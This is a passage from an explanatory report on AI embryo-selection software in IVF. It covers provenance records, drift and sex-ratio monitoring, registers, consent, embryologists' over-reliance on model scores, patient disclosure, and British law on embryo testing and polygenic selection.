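
| Field | Entry in this case | Use after someone finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Name, version 2.1, date of installation | Find every patient whose embryos this version scored |
| Threshold | Discard below 6.0 | Find embryos lost because of the fault, such as E |
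| Training population | Number of embryos, clinics, cameras and years | Check whether other versions trained on the same data share the fault |
| Inputs | Videos of all five embryos, with camera and position | Score the embryos again with a corrected model |
| Sibling scores | 8.9, 8.6, 8.2, 7.1, 5.8 | See whether the order changes |
| Choice and fate of each embryo | A transferred, B to D frozen, E discarded | Link the decision to a birth and find embryos the patient can still use |
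| Override | None | Establish whether the score decided the transfer |

Embryo B is still in storage, so the clinic can tell the patient that it now ranks first if she wants another child. The clinic can also tell her that embryo E, which has already been discarded, was probably worth keeping.

The record cannot show that the patient would have had a different child but for the fault. Without it, the clinic would have transferred embryo B first. If B had a 40% chance of producing a baby, there was a 60% chance that the transfer would have failed and the clinic would have transferred embryo A next. The most anyone can show when tracing one birth back to a model is that the fault changed the order of transfer.

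The inputs to a polygenic score would be the DNA readings from the embryo and its parents, the weights and the reference population. For a rare variant, the laboratory would record the evidence, the model's score and the date of the classification. These files are more sensitive than videos, particularly when they describe siblings that were never born, so a clinic would need strict rules on who can see them and how long to keep them.

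Storing the images is a minor obstacle. iDAScore uses 8.4 million pixels per embryo, which take up about 8.4 megabytes uncompressed, so 1,000 patients a year with five embryos each would need about 42 gigabytes. Keeping old software running may be harder. To reproduce a score, the developer has to preserve a working copy of every version, because a retrained model may rank the same embryos differently.

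Part of the record already has a standard format. openEHR, an organisation that publishes open designs for health records, has a template called *Oocyte and Embryo assessment* with fields for each embryo's unique identifier, stage of development and time-lapse events. Developers could add fields for the model, its version and the embryo's score.

Researchers are also expected to report much of this information in clinical studies. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for randomised trials of AI, covers the version of the algorithm, how researchers obtained the inputs, how the output contributed to decisions and what errors occurred. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models, covers where the data came from. Both checklists apply to published research, so a clinic could use a model from a well-reported trial and still have no record of which version scored a particular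 embryo.

### What each kind of check can find

*Validation* before use tests a model on embryos not used to train it, ideally photographed with the clinic's own equipment. It can reveal poor accuracy, or a skew towards one sex if the embryos' sex is known. Many models have had only weak versions of this test. In February 2026, members of HFEA's scientific advisory committee noted that, apart from iDAScore, most systems for predicting aspects of treatment had not been tested in randomised trials. Most had only internal validation, on data held back from the original set, or temporal validation, on later patients from the same source.

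Validation cannot reveal problems that begin after installation, such as *drift*, a change in a model's performance over time. HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2025) papers warn that an adaptive system may take in new data without anyone revalidating the system. A model that never changes can also drift if the clinic replaces a camera or starts treating different patients.

The quickest way to notice drift is to monitor the scores, since they are available months before any birth. If scores have a standard deviation of 2, a clinic needs about 126 unrelated embryos for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change in the average. Sibling embryos tend to have similar scores, so each one adds less information. With five embryos per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between siblings, the clinic would need about 380 embryos from 75 patients. Many clinics treat 75 patients within a few months.

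But a change in average scores may be harmless. If a new camera raises every score by half a point, the order within each cohort stays the same, and the change matters only if there is a fixed cut-off. The lighting fault above is more serious because it affected only some siblings. To find it, someone would have to compare scores by position in the dish.

Pregnancy rates take longer to show a problem. Detecting a fall from 46% to 36% with the same power would take about 190 transfers, and detecting a fall from 46% to 41% would take about 770.

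In a *local audit*, staff compare a sample of past decisions with the clinic's written procedure. They might find that someone installed an update without testing it, or that embryologists overruled the model without recording why. These checks need few cases. If 2% of decisions have a missing override record, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

An outsider would find it much harder to learn what a clinic does. Members of the HFEA committee suggested reviewing clinic websites to see where AI is used, but acknowledged that this would not be a comprehensive audit. Inspectors have also begun asking clinics about AI and its validation.

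Only follow-up of children can reveal effects on their health after birth. At the June 2026 meeting, the HFEA's advisers noted a lack of prospective long-term studies of new methods for testing eggs, sperm and embryos. They suggested considering ways to encourage longer-term data collection, because interventions in early development may have effects later in life.

### How many births it takes to see a shift

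Suppose the usual share of boys is 51.2% and a model raises it to 54.2%. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (the *power* of the test) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. With *p*₀ as the usual share and *p*₁ as the new one, the number of births needed is approximately:

*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

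The numerator is about 1.96 and the denominator is 0.03², or 0.0009, so the auditor needs about 2,200 births. The size of the shift matters most, because halving it quadruples the number of births needed.

US figures give a sense of how long one clinic would take. CDC, the US public health agency, counts about 500 fertility clinics, and ASRM reports that IVF led to more than 100,000 births in the 2024 data, an average of about 200 per clinic. The table compares a clinic of this size that uses the model for every patient with a register that records 10,000 births a year after use of the same model.

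| Change | Births needed | One average clinic | Pooled register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of boys rises by 10 points | 190 | 1 year | 1 week |
| Share of boys rises by 3 points | 2,200 | 11 years | 3 months |
| Share of boys rises by 1 point | 19,600 | 98 years | 2 years |
| A condition doubles from 1 to 2 per 1,000 births | 9,900 | 50 years | 1 year |

A single clinic could therefore notice a very large skew, but by the time it could detect a three-point skew, the model's developer would probably have released several new versions. A clinic is also unlikely to detect a doubling in the rate of a rare disease. Detecting these effects requires pooled data that link every birth to a model and version.

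The calculation assumes that the auditor knows the right baseline. The share of boys in the general population is a poor choice, because embryologists' grades also seem to favour male embryos. An auditor who used it might blame the model for a skew that already existed. Comparing births after AI selection with births after manual grading over the same period is fairer, but it requires about 4,350 births in each group. The two groups may still differ in other ways, such as the patients' age or whether the clinic used ICSI.

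Testing many clinics also produces false alarms. If 500 clinics each test their sex ratio once a year at the 5% level, about 25 will raise an alarm each year even if none has a skewed model. A register could use a stricter threshold and then check any alarm against new births.

Ueno and colleagues propose a much more efficient test, which compares the scores of sibling embryos of known sex. If male embryos score 0.2 standard deviations higher than their sisters, an auditor would need about 620 brother-sister pairs to detect the bias. Detecting it from birth records alone would take at least 2,500 births if each patient had two embryos. A clinic can run the sibling test only if it keeps the scores of the embryos it did not choose.

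### What the registers contain

Britain's register of IVF treatment is one of the best places to look for such effects, and it is large enough to reveal a small skew. HFEA's *Data research* says the register covers around two million IVF cycles and more than 400,000 live births since 1991, and includes each baby's sex and birth weight. It also lists a 2019 study of the sex ratio at birth that used data from 1,376,454 treatment cycles.

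But researchers could not use the HFEA register to attribute a skew to a model. The HFEA does not collect embryo images, quality grades or details of the equipment used to prepare embryos. The only information it collects on embryo quality is the stage of development at transfer. Its outline of the register does not mention an AI tool, version or score.

The register contains some information about unchosen embryos. According to Mellowood Medical, which supplies software to clinics, the embryo creation form covers the embryos created and what happened to them. HFEA's *Collecting and recording information for the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* also requires clinics to report whether they used, stored, donated or discarded thawed embryos. Researchers can therefore learn that a clinic discarded an embryo, but not whether it did so because of a low score.

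Because the register has a field for PGT-A, researchers in a recent study could compare cycles that included the test with other cycles. They found lower live birth rates with PGT-A in routine practice. HFEA's advisers pointed out that the study was observational, covered treatment from 2012 to 2018 and included few women over 40. A study of AI selection would have the same weaknesses, but researchers can't make the same comparison for AI until the register has a field for it.

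It is less clear whether other national registers identify AI use. American law requires clinics to report the embryology laboratories they work with and the characteristics and outcomes of each cycle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Regulation and Oversight*. UNSW's *What is assisted reproductive technology?* describes a similar register for about 100 clinics in Australia and New Zealand, with annual audits of the data. Broad categories such as "cycle characteristics" may not require a clinic to name its model. Dirican notes that registry data on AI-supported cycles are beginning to emerge, so some registers can evidently identify these cycles.

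Most recent proposals for new register fields address other gaps. CDC (2024) announced additional fields for the American register from reporting year 2025, after proposing that clinics report the date they froze embryos. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *Our response to the CDC on reporting of pregnancy success rates* (2024) asked for more, including the number of embryos each clinic discards or donates to research. Those counts would show how much selection takes place, but not what role a model played in it.

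Europe may have an easier route. ESHRE's *EuMAR pilot study plan* describes a European register that gives each patient a unique code, so that researchers can link a patient's treatments over time. The plans published by ESHRE (2025) include procedures for adding modules and linking to other registers. A small AI module that recorded the model, its version and whether the clinic followed the ranking would support most of the calculations above. Clinics could keep the videos and sibling scores and share them only when someone had a reason to ask.

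### Following the children

Researchers have already linked the British register to other records to study cancer in children born after IVF. Current projects cover hospital admissions and school results. If the register recorded which embryos AI had selected, researchers could use the same methods to compare children born from those embryos with others born after IVF.

HFEA must exclude data recorded after October 2009 from research once the child reaches 16. A study using the register could therefore look for childhood cancer, but not for the heart disease or type 2 diabetes that parents might hope to avoid with a polygenic score. Patients can also refuse to let researchers use their identifiable information, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree.

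The register is also slow. Clinics report a pregnancy's outcome up to 52 weeks after the transfer, and data typically become available about two years after treatment. Once a panel has approved a project, researchers usually wait at least five more months. During that time a clinic could treat hundreds more patients with a faulty model, so follow-up cannot replace monitoring the model's scores.

### Consent to reuse embryo images and genomes

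A provenance record should also make it possible to find out whose data trained the model. A patient who agrees to have her embryos scored may not have agreed to let a company train its next model on images of them. HFEA's papers warn that patients and clinics may not know about such reuse, and that it may go beyond the original consent.

*AI-assisted IVF company websites* (Du and Zhang, 2026) examined how 21 companies described their products. Only seven gave the size of their development dataset, and five described its diversity. Thirteen linked to a privacy policy, but none of these policies covered how patients' health data is processed when a clinic uses the product. All 21 websites mentioned benefits, and none explicitly set out the risks.

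Fifteen of the companies said on their websites that studies had validated their product. These figures are from August 2023, and a company may disclose more in its research papers or contracts with clinics, but a patient is more likely to read the website than the contract.

One company in the sample did explain its data sources. Partner clinics send it embryo images and videos, together with the patient's age, body mass index, drug treatment, genetic test results and outcome. The clinics remove names and contact details before sharing the data, and the company says it uses the data only for research and to train its algorithms. The disclosure is useful, but a patient cannot learn from it whether her own clinic is a partner.

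Removing names protects patients better in image data than in DNA data. An embryo's genome contains information about both genetic parents, including any donors, and about their relatives. If the embryo becomes a child, the dataset also contains the genome of a person who never agreed to be in it. A clinic should therefore ask for consent to use images and DNA separately, and ask both genetic parents for consent to use the DNA.

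Withdrawing consent is difficult after training. A company can delete a patient's videos, but the model retains what it learned from them unless the company retrains it, which may change other patients' rankings. A list of the datasets used to train each version would at least let the company tell the patient which models used her data and leave her data out of the next one.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their datasets private, and patients have their own reasons to want this. But outsiders then can't check whether the test embryos were also in the training data, or whether a fault came from one clinic's images. ASRM lists data ownership among the complex questions that remain even if a model works. Developers can disclose a good deal without releasing any images. Vitrolife's researchers, for example, published the number of clinics, embryos and known outcomes behind iDAScore.

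### In-house tools and a clinic's own figures

Some clinics build their own models. This can make the training data easier to trace, because they come from the clinic's own patients and equipment, and staff can look up the original videos. The disadvantage is that the same organisation may develop the model, test it and charge patients for it.

Esca van Blarikom and Manuela Perrotta compared how clinic websites, newspapers and professional publications in Britain and the Netherlands present AI in IVF. Van Blarikom's university, King's College London, summarised the study in *AI Embryo Selection Keeps Failing Its Trials. British Clinics Sell It Anyway* (King's Global Affairs, 2026). One British group charges £995 a cycle for an in-house AI tool. The group's evidence for the tool is a set of retrospective studies by its own staff, which show only a marginal gain.

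The researchers found that British clinics often present AI as a shift from slow, costly trials to data-driven care. They argue that clinics' own results then replace independent trials as proof. Most Dutch clinics are more cautious, and many direct patients to a large Dutch trial in which time-lapse imaging and its selection software did not raise pregnancy rates.

Payment probably explains much of the difference. Dutch basic insurance covers the first three cycles for each ongoing pregnancy, and clinics are not allowed to charge patients for unproven extras. In Britain, patients paid privately for about three-quarters of IVF cycles in 2023. Dutch clinics' caution also partly serves their own interests, since it gives patients a reason to stay when about 2,000 a year go abroad for treatment. Public and private clinics also differ in this way. Dutch clinics owned by an international fertility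 network use language much like that of the British market.

The study analyses what clinics and publications say, so it cannot show whether the £995 tool works. King's Global Affairs also objects that time-lapse imaging helps companies build proprietary datasets and algorithms, which they then sell back to the patients whose embryos supplied the data. This objection applies even if the tool works, and it is strongest when the main benefit is saving embryologists' time, because the clinic gains from that whether or not the patient does.

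A clinic's own figures are weak evidence of a model's effect, even when the clinic reports them honestly. If its pregnancy rate rises from 40% in the 500 transfers before it adopts a model to 43% in the 500 after, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −3 to +9 points, which is compatible with a small loss or a large gain. A new culture fluid or younger patients could also explain the rise. The clinic could produce better evidence by publishing its analysis plan first, randomly assigning patients to the model or to manual grading, and letting an outside group analyse the results together with those of other clinics.

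## Human review and informed consent

In a provenance record, the entry "Override: none" can mean that an embryologist examined every embryo and agreed with the model, or that she approved the list without looking. A reviewer can protect patients from a model's mistakes only if she can do four things:

- see evidence that does not come from the model, such as the embryo images
- disagree without attracting blame for the disagreement itself
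- change the outcome, such as which embryo the clinic transfers
- learn later whether the change was right

A reviewer can sign a ranked list without meeting any of the four conditions. How fully she can meet them depends on her job and on what the model predicts.

| | Embryologist with two near-equal scores | Genetic counsellor with a polygenic report | Laboratory scientist with a variant prediction |
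|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | Images of both embryos | Family history and embryo grades, but nothing that checks the score itself | Family studies, laboratory experiments and how common the variant is |
| Room to disagree | Depends on the clinic | Can advise against using the ranking | Classification rules expect her to weigh the prediction |
| Power over the outcome | Can reorder the embryos | Only through the couple's decision | Can change the variant's class |
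| Chance to learn | Result of the transferred embryo only | Almost none for decades | Later reclassifications, but nothing from discarded embryos |

### How often embryologists agree

Access to the images helps only if the embryologist can read them reliably. In the study mentioned earlier, *Inter-observer and intra-observer agreement between embryologists* (Storr, Venetis and colleagues, 2017), all ten embryologists chose the same embryo in only 50 of 100 cases. At least six agreed in 93 cases, so most of the disputed cases still had a majority choice. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.73. Agreement may be lower elsewhere, because the researchers picked the ten best graders from five clinics that belonged to one organisation and had similar policies.

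The ten embryologists agreed more on which embryo to choose than on grades, since two embryologists can grade an embryo differently and still both prefer it to its siblings. When the researchers added a day-3 image of each embryo, agreement fell slightly, to a kappa of 0.68.

Similar embryos are much harder to tell apart. Fordham, Rosentraub and colleagues (2022), in *Embryologist agreement when assessing blastocyst implantation probability*, asked 36 embryologists to rate 136 embryos' chances of implanting from time-lapse videos. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for embryos of top or poor quality and 0.25 for those of fair quality. Their ratings had an AUC of 0.53 for fair embryos and 0.54 for top ones, barely better than guessing. A neural network the team built for this task reached 0.67 and 0.77, respectively.

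Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in the test described earlier, in which embryologists tried to pick the one embryo in four that had led to pregnancy. In 70 of the 90 questions, all four embryos were at the same stage of development, and the embryologists picked the right one 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In the other 20 questions, where the stages could differ, they were right 61% of the time. When they answered the same questions a month later, they changed about a quarter of their answers.

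An embryologist who sees scores of 8.7 and 8.6 can look at both embryos and reverse the ranking, but her preference may be little better than chance. She is more likely to help when there is a visible error, such as the software scoring a blurred video.

Disagreement matters more when it determines whether the clinic keeps or discards an embryo. Adolfsson and Andershed (2018), in *Morphology vs morphokinetics*, compared two embryologists' assessments of 99 blastocysts. The two gave the same Gardner grade to 55. When they instead recorded the timing of development and applied a fixed rule, they agreed on 83. But eight embryos would have been kept based on one embryologist's timings and discarded based on the other's.

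### How a score changes an embryologist's choice

People who review a machine's output may accept it with too little checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection* warns that this is most likely when a model appears highly accurate but people can only partly interpret it. HFEA staff add that routine reliance on AI may weaken clinicians' ability to challenge it.

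Kim and colleagues did not report separately how embryologists responded to right and wrong scores, but they did report average responses, which offer some indirect evidence. The team measured how far each embryologist moved towards the model after disagreeing with it, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as far as possible). The average was 0.58 for junior embryologists, who had up to five years' experience, and 0.44 for senior ones.

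Alone, junior embryologists were right 37% of the time, and the model was right 66% of the time. If they had switched to the model's choice in a random 58% of disagreements, with no sense of when it was wrong, they would have scored 0.42 × 37% + 0.58 × 66%, or about 54%. They actually scored 52%. The same calculation for senior embryologists gives 51%, and they scored 50%.

The calculation is rough, but it gives no sign that the embryologists followed correct scores more readily than wrong ones. Their results didn't suffer because the model was much better at the task than they were. If a fault had reduced the model to guessing, following it in the same way would have lowered the senior embryologists' result from 40% to about 33%.

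Palmer, Chavez-Badiola and colleagues (2025), in *Can artificial intelligence guided feedback improve embryologists' selection of euploid embryos*, tested a model that was wrong much more often. Nineteen embryologists ranked images by how likely each embryo was to be euploid, saw the assessment by the model ERICA, and then made a final choice. ERICA's first choice was euploid in 52% of cases, compared with 49% for the embryologists alone and 40% for random choice. Many embryologists changed their minds after seeing ERICA's assessment, but the changes produced no significant net gain or loss. Following ERICA every time would have improved their results by only three percentage points. Six authors had stakes in IVF technology companies.

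Neither team deliberately included wrong scores, and both used still images when no patient was waiting for the result. A more direct test would be to give an obviously good embryo a low score and count how many embryologists notice.

### Polygenic reports and variant predictions

A genetic counsellor can't check a polygenic ranking by looking at the embryos, because an embryo's risk of diabetes isn't visible. She can find out whether anyone has tested the score within families and in people of the couple's ancestry, and she can put the predicted difference in context.

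Suppose a report gives embryo A a 28% lifetime risk of type 2 diabetes and embryo B a 31% risk, but A has a 30% chance of producing a baby and B has a 50% chance. The counsellor can explain that choosing A over B would prevent about one case of diabetes in every 33 births and would lower the chance that the first transfer succeeds by 20 percentage points. Many couples would then choose B. Her explanation would have changed their choice even though she doesn't know whether the risk estimates are right and will probably never find out.

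The laboratory scientist has more evidence to review, because a prediction alone can't make a variant likely pathogenic. Her review is more independent if she adds up the other evidence before she sees the prediction. If the total is two points without the prediction and six with it, her notes show that the prediction moved the variant from uncertain to likely pathogenic. A colleague can then review the classification before the couple excludes any embryos. Running a second prediction program is a weaker check, because it may share the first one's errors.

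### The time that checking takes

Independent checking uses up the time that a model saves. In the iDAScore study, grading took 21 seconds per patient with the model and 208 by eye. An embryologist who graded every cohort before opening the scores would therefore need about 229 seconds per patient, which is longer than working without the model. ASRM describes the current advantages of AI grading as purely a workflow benefit and suggests that laboratories might leave grading to the model. Laboratories that do this lose the independent check.

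Clinics could compromise by checking only some cohorts. If embryologists graded independently for 30% of patients, the average time per patient would be 21 + 0.3 × 208, or about 83 seconds. A laboratory with 1,000 patients a year would still save about 35 hours a year, compared with 52 hours with no checking.

Embryologists seem to add least when checking cohorts with close scores, even though those are the obvious ones to check. Checking a random sample of cohorts would better reveal faults in scores that look decisive. It would also keep embryologists in practice, which matters if, as Dirican expects, their job becomes verifying the software's output, because someone who rarely grades embryos will find it hard to recognise a bad grade.

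### Designing a better review

Embryologists who grade embryos before seeing the model's score form an independent opinion, but they can still abandon it. In both experiments the embryologists chose first, and many still switched. Clinics could ask for a short reason whenever an embryologist switches to the model's choice or overrules it. Readable measurements may help with this. Knittel and colleagues report that the measurements in EmbryoProfiler helped users assess embryos confidently, though confidence is useful only if it falls when the software is wrong.

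Additional reviewers improve close calls only slightly. If three embryologists each pick the better of two similar embryos 55% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 57% of the time. The gain is smaller if all three have seen the same model score. In Kim and colleagues' study, agreement between embryologists rose from 0.39 to 0.52 once they saw the model's scores, so some of that agreement came from seeing the same scores.

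Discarding an embryo is irreversible, so clinics would do better to get a second reading first, from either a person or a properly tested model. European Medical Journal's *AI in Embryology* reports that general-purpose AI agreed poorly with embryologists' Gardner grades and that its assessments tended to be too pessimistic when it had no clinical information.

A log of overrides shows whether embryologists ever reject the model's recommendations. In the LOTUS trial, they did so for nearly one patient in five. If a clinic's log shows no overrides in several hundred patients, its staff are probably not checking the recommendations carefully.

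Judging whether the overrides were right is much harder, because the clinic sees only what happens to the embryo it transfers. If 45 of 100 overrides lead to pregnancy, the clinic can't tell whether the model's choices would have produced 40 pregnancies or 50. Clinics could find out by asking patients to accept a random choice between the two embryos when the embryologist and the model disagree. Detecting a difference between pregnancy rates of 40% and 50% would take about 385 patients in each group, so several clinics would probably have to pool their results.

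Embryologists also need to feel safe overruling the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Routine IVF Practice* raises the problem of who is accountable when an embryologist overrides a recommendation that might have succeeded. If managers investigate failures after an override but not failures after an accepted recommendation, staff will learn that accepting is safer. Managers should review both kinds of failure in the same way.

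Practice cases can provide some of the feedback that real transfers don't. In Palmer and colleagues' training tool, embryologists found out immediately whether the embryo they had chosen was euploid. A clinic could add some deliberately wrong scores to a similar tool and see which ones its staff catch.

### What patients expect to be told

Patients do not see the review, so they may not know that a model is involved unless the clinic tells them. In a very small survey by the HFEA, patients expected the same level of information about AI as about any other part of their treatment, including its risks, benefits and costs. In interviews for *Two sides of the same algorithm*, patients and professionals considered disclosure important. One professional favoured giving patients as much information as possible "without freaking them out". Some patients also wanted to know about the model's limits,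 any known biases, and how the clinic would use and store the scores.

*Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* describes a survey of 200 fertility patients, of whom 55% generally supported AI in medicine but only 46% trusted AI-informed reproductive care. Patients also wanted to know why a system had ranked one embryo above another. A clinic that uses a black-box model can't explain the ranking of a particular pair of embryos, and should tell patients that it can't.

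A clinic could cover the most important facts about a model such as iDAScore in a few sentences. It would tell the patient that software ranks her embryos from video, and how the embryologist checks the ranking. It would add that trials have not shown that the software leads to more births, and that in one large study boys were more common among babies from high-scoring embryos. The clinic should also tell her whether it would discard an embryo because of a low score, and whether she can have her embryos graded by eye instead. It needs her separate consent to use her images to train future models.

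### The embryologist's private reasoning

Some people consider this disclosure unnecessary. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* sets out the argument that patients already agree to embryo selection when they choose fertility treatment, and that using a model may not fundamentally change the nature or risks of that selection. Patients don't consent to an embryologist's private reasoning either, and clinics don't normally tell them that a colleague on a different shift might have picked another embryo.

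Consent covers facts that could change a patient's decision. Most of an embryologist's reasoning would not do so, but the use of AI could for at least some patients, since fewer than half of those surveyed trusted it in reproductive care. Using a model may also mean that the patient pays an extra fee, a company wants the embryo videos, or the clinic discards embryos that score below a cut-off. A patient could reasonably object to any of these even if she had no interest in how the software worked.

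The objection does expose an inconsistency. If a clinic tells patients that embryos with high AI scores are more often male, it should also tell them that the same is true of embryos that embryologists grade highly. This is a reason to tell patients more about ordinary grading by embryologists, which they may wrongly assume is neutral.

### Refusing the model

It is unclear how many clinics let patients opt out of AI scoring, according to *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment*. Some of the evidence on whether patients want this choice comes from heart care, where the stakes and alternatives differ. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 participants considered it important to be involved in deciding whether to use AI in their care. Others were comfortable deferring to their care team but still wanted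 to know about the use of AI.

There is a strong case for letting patients refuse AI embryo ranking, because they give up no proven benefit and refusal takes only about three minutes of an embryologist's time. If a later trial found a real improvement, refusing would mean giving up that benefit, but a patient who understood this could still reasonably refuse.

If a patient refuses AI scoring, that refusal has to change how her embryos are chosen. When the software scores every embryo automatically and the embryologist sees the scores, they may influence the choice even though the patient has opted out. The clinic would have to hide the scores and would need embryologists who still grade well by eye. *Artificial Intelligence in Routine IVF Practice* warns that patients may feel pressured to accept a ranking without understanding its limits. Clinics can reduce that pressure by offering the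 choice before egg collection, when patients have no high-scoring embryo to give up.

Opting out makes less sense for variant predictions, which are one part of the evidence. A couple can decline a genetic test, but asking the laboratory to ignore some of the evidence would only make the result less reliable.

### Consent to thousands of conditions

A couple using PGT-M to test their embryos for Huntington's disease can learn about the symptoms, the usual age of onset and the accuracy of the test, and decide in advance what they would do with each possible result. Nobody can prepare this way for a test that covers about 2,000 hereditary diseases. Spending one minute on each would take about 33 hours, and a full report on five embryos would contain about 10,000 results.

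The couple can't assume they will never get a rare result, because many small chances add up. In the study of 50 donated embryos described earlier, a fifth had an unexpected variant that was harmful or probably harmful. At that rate, a couple with five embryos would receive one such result on average.

Some results also reveal other people's genetic risks. If an embryo has inherited a variant that raises the risk of cancer, at least one genetic parent has it too and may not have wanted to know. If the embryo becomes a child, the parents may know about a risk of adult-onset disease that the child would have preferred not to discover.

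Patients are interested in broad testing but aware of these problems. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* reports that 24 of 26 American IVF patients interviewed were at least conditionally interested in polygenic screening. Their concerns included information overload, psychological harm and uncertain outcomes. In a survey of 641 IVF patients or their partners, 80% accepted whole-genome sequencing of embryos to reduce the risk of adult-onset disease. This support shows that people want the option, but they may accept a test in principle without understanding what it might find.

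A more practical approach is to ask couples before the test which categories of result they consent to receive, such as serious childhood diseases, treatable diseases, adult-onset diseases, uncertain variants and polygenic risks. The laboratory would not report the categories they declined. Couples could also decide in advance how to use each category. For example, they might exclude any embryo with a fatal childhood disease but consider adult-onset risks only when choosing between embryos of similar quality.

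Couples can manage five decisions, but broad categories group together conditions that differ in important ways. Huntington's disease and inherited cancers can both begin in adulthood, but the Huntington's variant nearly always causes illness if the person lives long enough, while many people with a cancer variant never develop cancer. A counsellor would still have to explain each condition that appears in the results, and couples should be free to change their rules after that conversation. They could then decide to disregard a result, but it would be too late to avoid learning it.

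## What British regulators require and lack

Two sets of rules apply to AI in embryo selection in Britain, and a tool can satisfy one while breaking the other. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which the HFEA enforces, limits the purposes for which a clinic may test an embryo, even if the couple consents to other tests. Parliament last revised the Act's rules on embryo testing in 2008. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces, cover the software as a product.

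### The test and the software

An image score normally raises only the question of whether the software meets the rules for medical devices. iDAScore, for example, scores an embryo from a video and reports nothing about its genes. The HFEA's standard licence conditions let clinics use non-invasive procedures to select embryos for viability, so a clinic can use the score without needing one of the Act's reasons for testing.

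For a polygenic score, the first question is whether the Act allows the testing. If the Act does not allow a clinic to select embryos for low diabetes risk, the clinic cannot lawfully use a score to do so, even if the software is accurate and has the right safety mark.

Both questions apply to models that predict chromosome number. After a clinic asked about a non-invasive test of this kind, several members of the HFEA's scientific committee met to consider it. The committee's June 2026 minutes record their view that a clinic needs an embryo-testing licence for any test that derives genetic information, even without a biopsy. The HFEA says the committee would also have to authorise the method before clinics could use it.

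The minutes do not specify whether the test used images or traces of DNA, but their wording seems broad enough to cover both. Whether a clinic needs authorisation may therefore depend on how a score is labelled. Euploid embryos have higher iDAScores on average, but a clinic that uses the score to judge viability is not running a genetic test. If a company converted the same score into a "70% chance of being euploid", a clinic would probably need authorisation to use it.

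| Tool | Does embryo-testing law allow it? | Is the software a medical device? |
|---|---|---|
| Image score for the chance of pregnancy | Yes, as a non-invasive test of viability | Yes |
| Image model for chromosome number | Probably only with a testing licence and an authorised method | Yes |
| Polygenic score used to choose an embryo | No, in the HFEA's view | Makes no difference to the answer on testing |
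| Chatbot that explains a genetic report | It does not test the embryo | Not always |

### The permitted purposes

The Act bans all embryo testing and then lists five exceptions, the permitted purposes. A licensed clinic may test an embryo to find out:

- whether it has an abnormality in a gene, a chromosome or a mitochondrion (a structure in the cell with its own DNA) that may affect its capacity to result in a live birth
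- whether it has a genetic abnormality that can cause a serious disability or illness, if there is a particular risk of such an abnormality in that case
- its sex, if there is a particular risk of a serious condition that affects only one sex or affects one significantly more than the other
- whether the child's tissue would match that of a seriously ill brother or sister who could be treated with it
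- whose eggs and sperm produced it, if this has become uncertain

PGT-A falls under the live-birth purpose and PGT-M under the serious-disease purpose. Clinics can use PGT-M only for conditions that an HFEA committee has approved as serious enough. The list of approved conditions has grown from 438 in January 2016 to more than 2,000. Reviewers are now checking whether all of them still qualify, since new treatments may make a condition less serious.

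The Act also says that a clinic must not prefer an embryo known to have a seriously harmful abnormality to one not known to have it. In the example in the first section, embryo A had the best grade but carried a disease variant, so a British clinic that knew about the variant could not choose A over B, whatever their image scores.

### Sex selection and unintended skew

A clinic's licence cannot authorise any practice "designed to secure" a child of one sex rather than the other, except to avoid a serious sex-linked condition. This ban probably does not cover an unintended skew from image scores, even a large one. In the Wuhan study, boys made up 61% of births from the highest-scoring embryos, but a clinic that ranks embryos by their chance of implanting is not trying to produce boys.

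Correcting the skew could be legally harder than leaving it alone. Software that subtracts points from male embryos needs each embryo's sex as an input, and none of the permitted purposes covers determining sex to adjust a score. Even if a chromosome test has already revealed the sex, the licence conditions prohibit using that information to select embryos of a particular sex for social reasons. A clinic could argue that it only wants a neutral ranking, but using a model whose developer removed the skew during training would be legally safer.

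### Why the HFEA considers polygenic selection unlawful

Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, set out the regulator's legal argument in *Why PGT-P is not lawful in the UK*, published in BioNews in February 2026. The Act allows embryo testing for serious disease only where there is a particular risk, which he says arises when patients or their families are known to carry a serious heritable condition. He adds that the conditions in polygenic reports would not meet the Act's further requirement of a significant risk of serious illness. The HFEA also argues that a polygenic score does not identify a particular abnormality in a gene, chromosome or mitochondrion.

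The last argument is the strongest. In the earlier example of two embryos with a 28% and a 31% risk of type 2 diabetes, the difference comes from common variants that many healthy people also carry, and it would be hard to call any of them an abnormality. A strong family history of diabetes might help a couple show a particular risk, but it would not make those variants an abnormality.

Thompson also argues that polygenic screening doesn't work well enough and may lower the chance of a healthy baby by leaving fewer embryos to transfer. HFEA's *Embryo testing and treatments for disease* gives patients a similar warning. But these are arguments about whether Parliament should allow the test. A reply, BioNews' *PGT-P in the UK*, points out that British law does not require clinical proof before a clinic uses a technology, and gives the example of egg freezing, which British clinics offered while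 ASRM still considered it experimental.

The reply correctly separates evidence from legality, but better scores would not make polygenic selection lawful, because it is not among the five purposes the Act permits. The reply also compares it to PGT-A, which clinics may offer to patients with no family history of disease. That comparison is weak because the Act permits PGT-A under a separate purpose that does not require a particular risk.

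Both sides accept that Parliament would have to decide on any change. Cristina Hickman, an embryologist who founded a London fertility clinic, argues in BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK* for a regulated service that would exclude selection for intelligence or cosmetic traits. The HFEA has proposals for modernising the Act, but the government left them out of its legislative programme in May 2026.

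### Scoring British embryos abroad

Some patients get around the restriction by obtaining their embryos' genetic data after a lawful test in Britain, sending it to a company abroad, usually in the United States, and then asking the British clinic to transfer a particular embryo. BioNews' *Remarks from the fertility regulator* reports that the HFEA's chair, Julia Chain, has acknowledged that this is a challenge.

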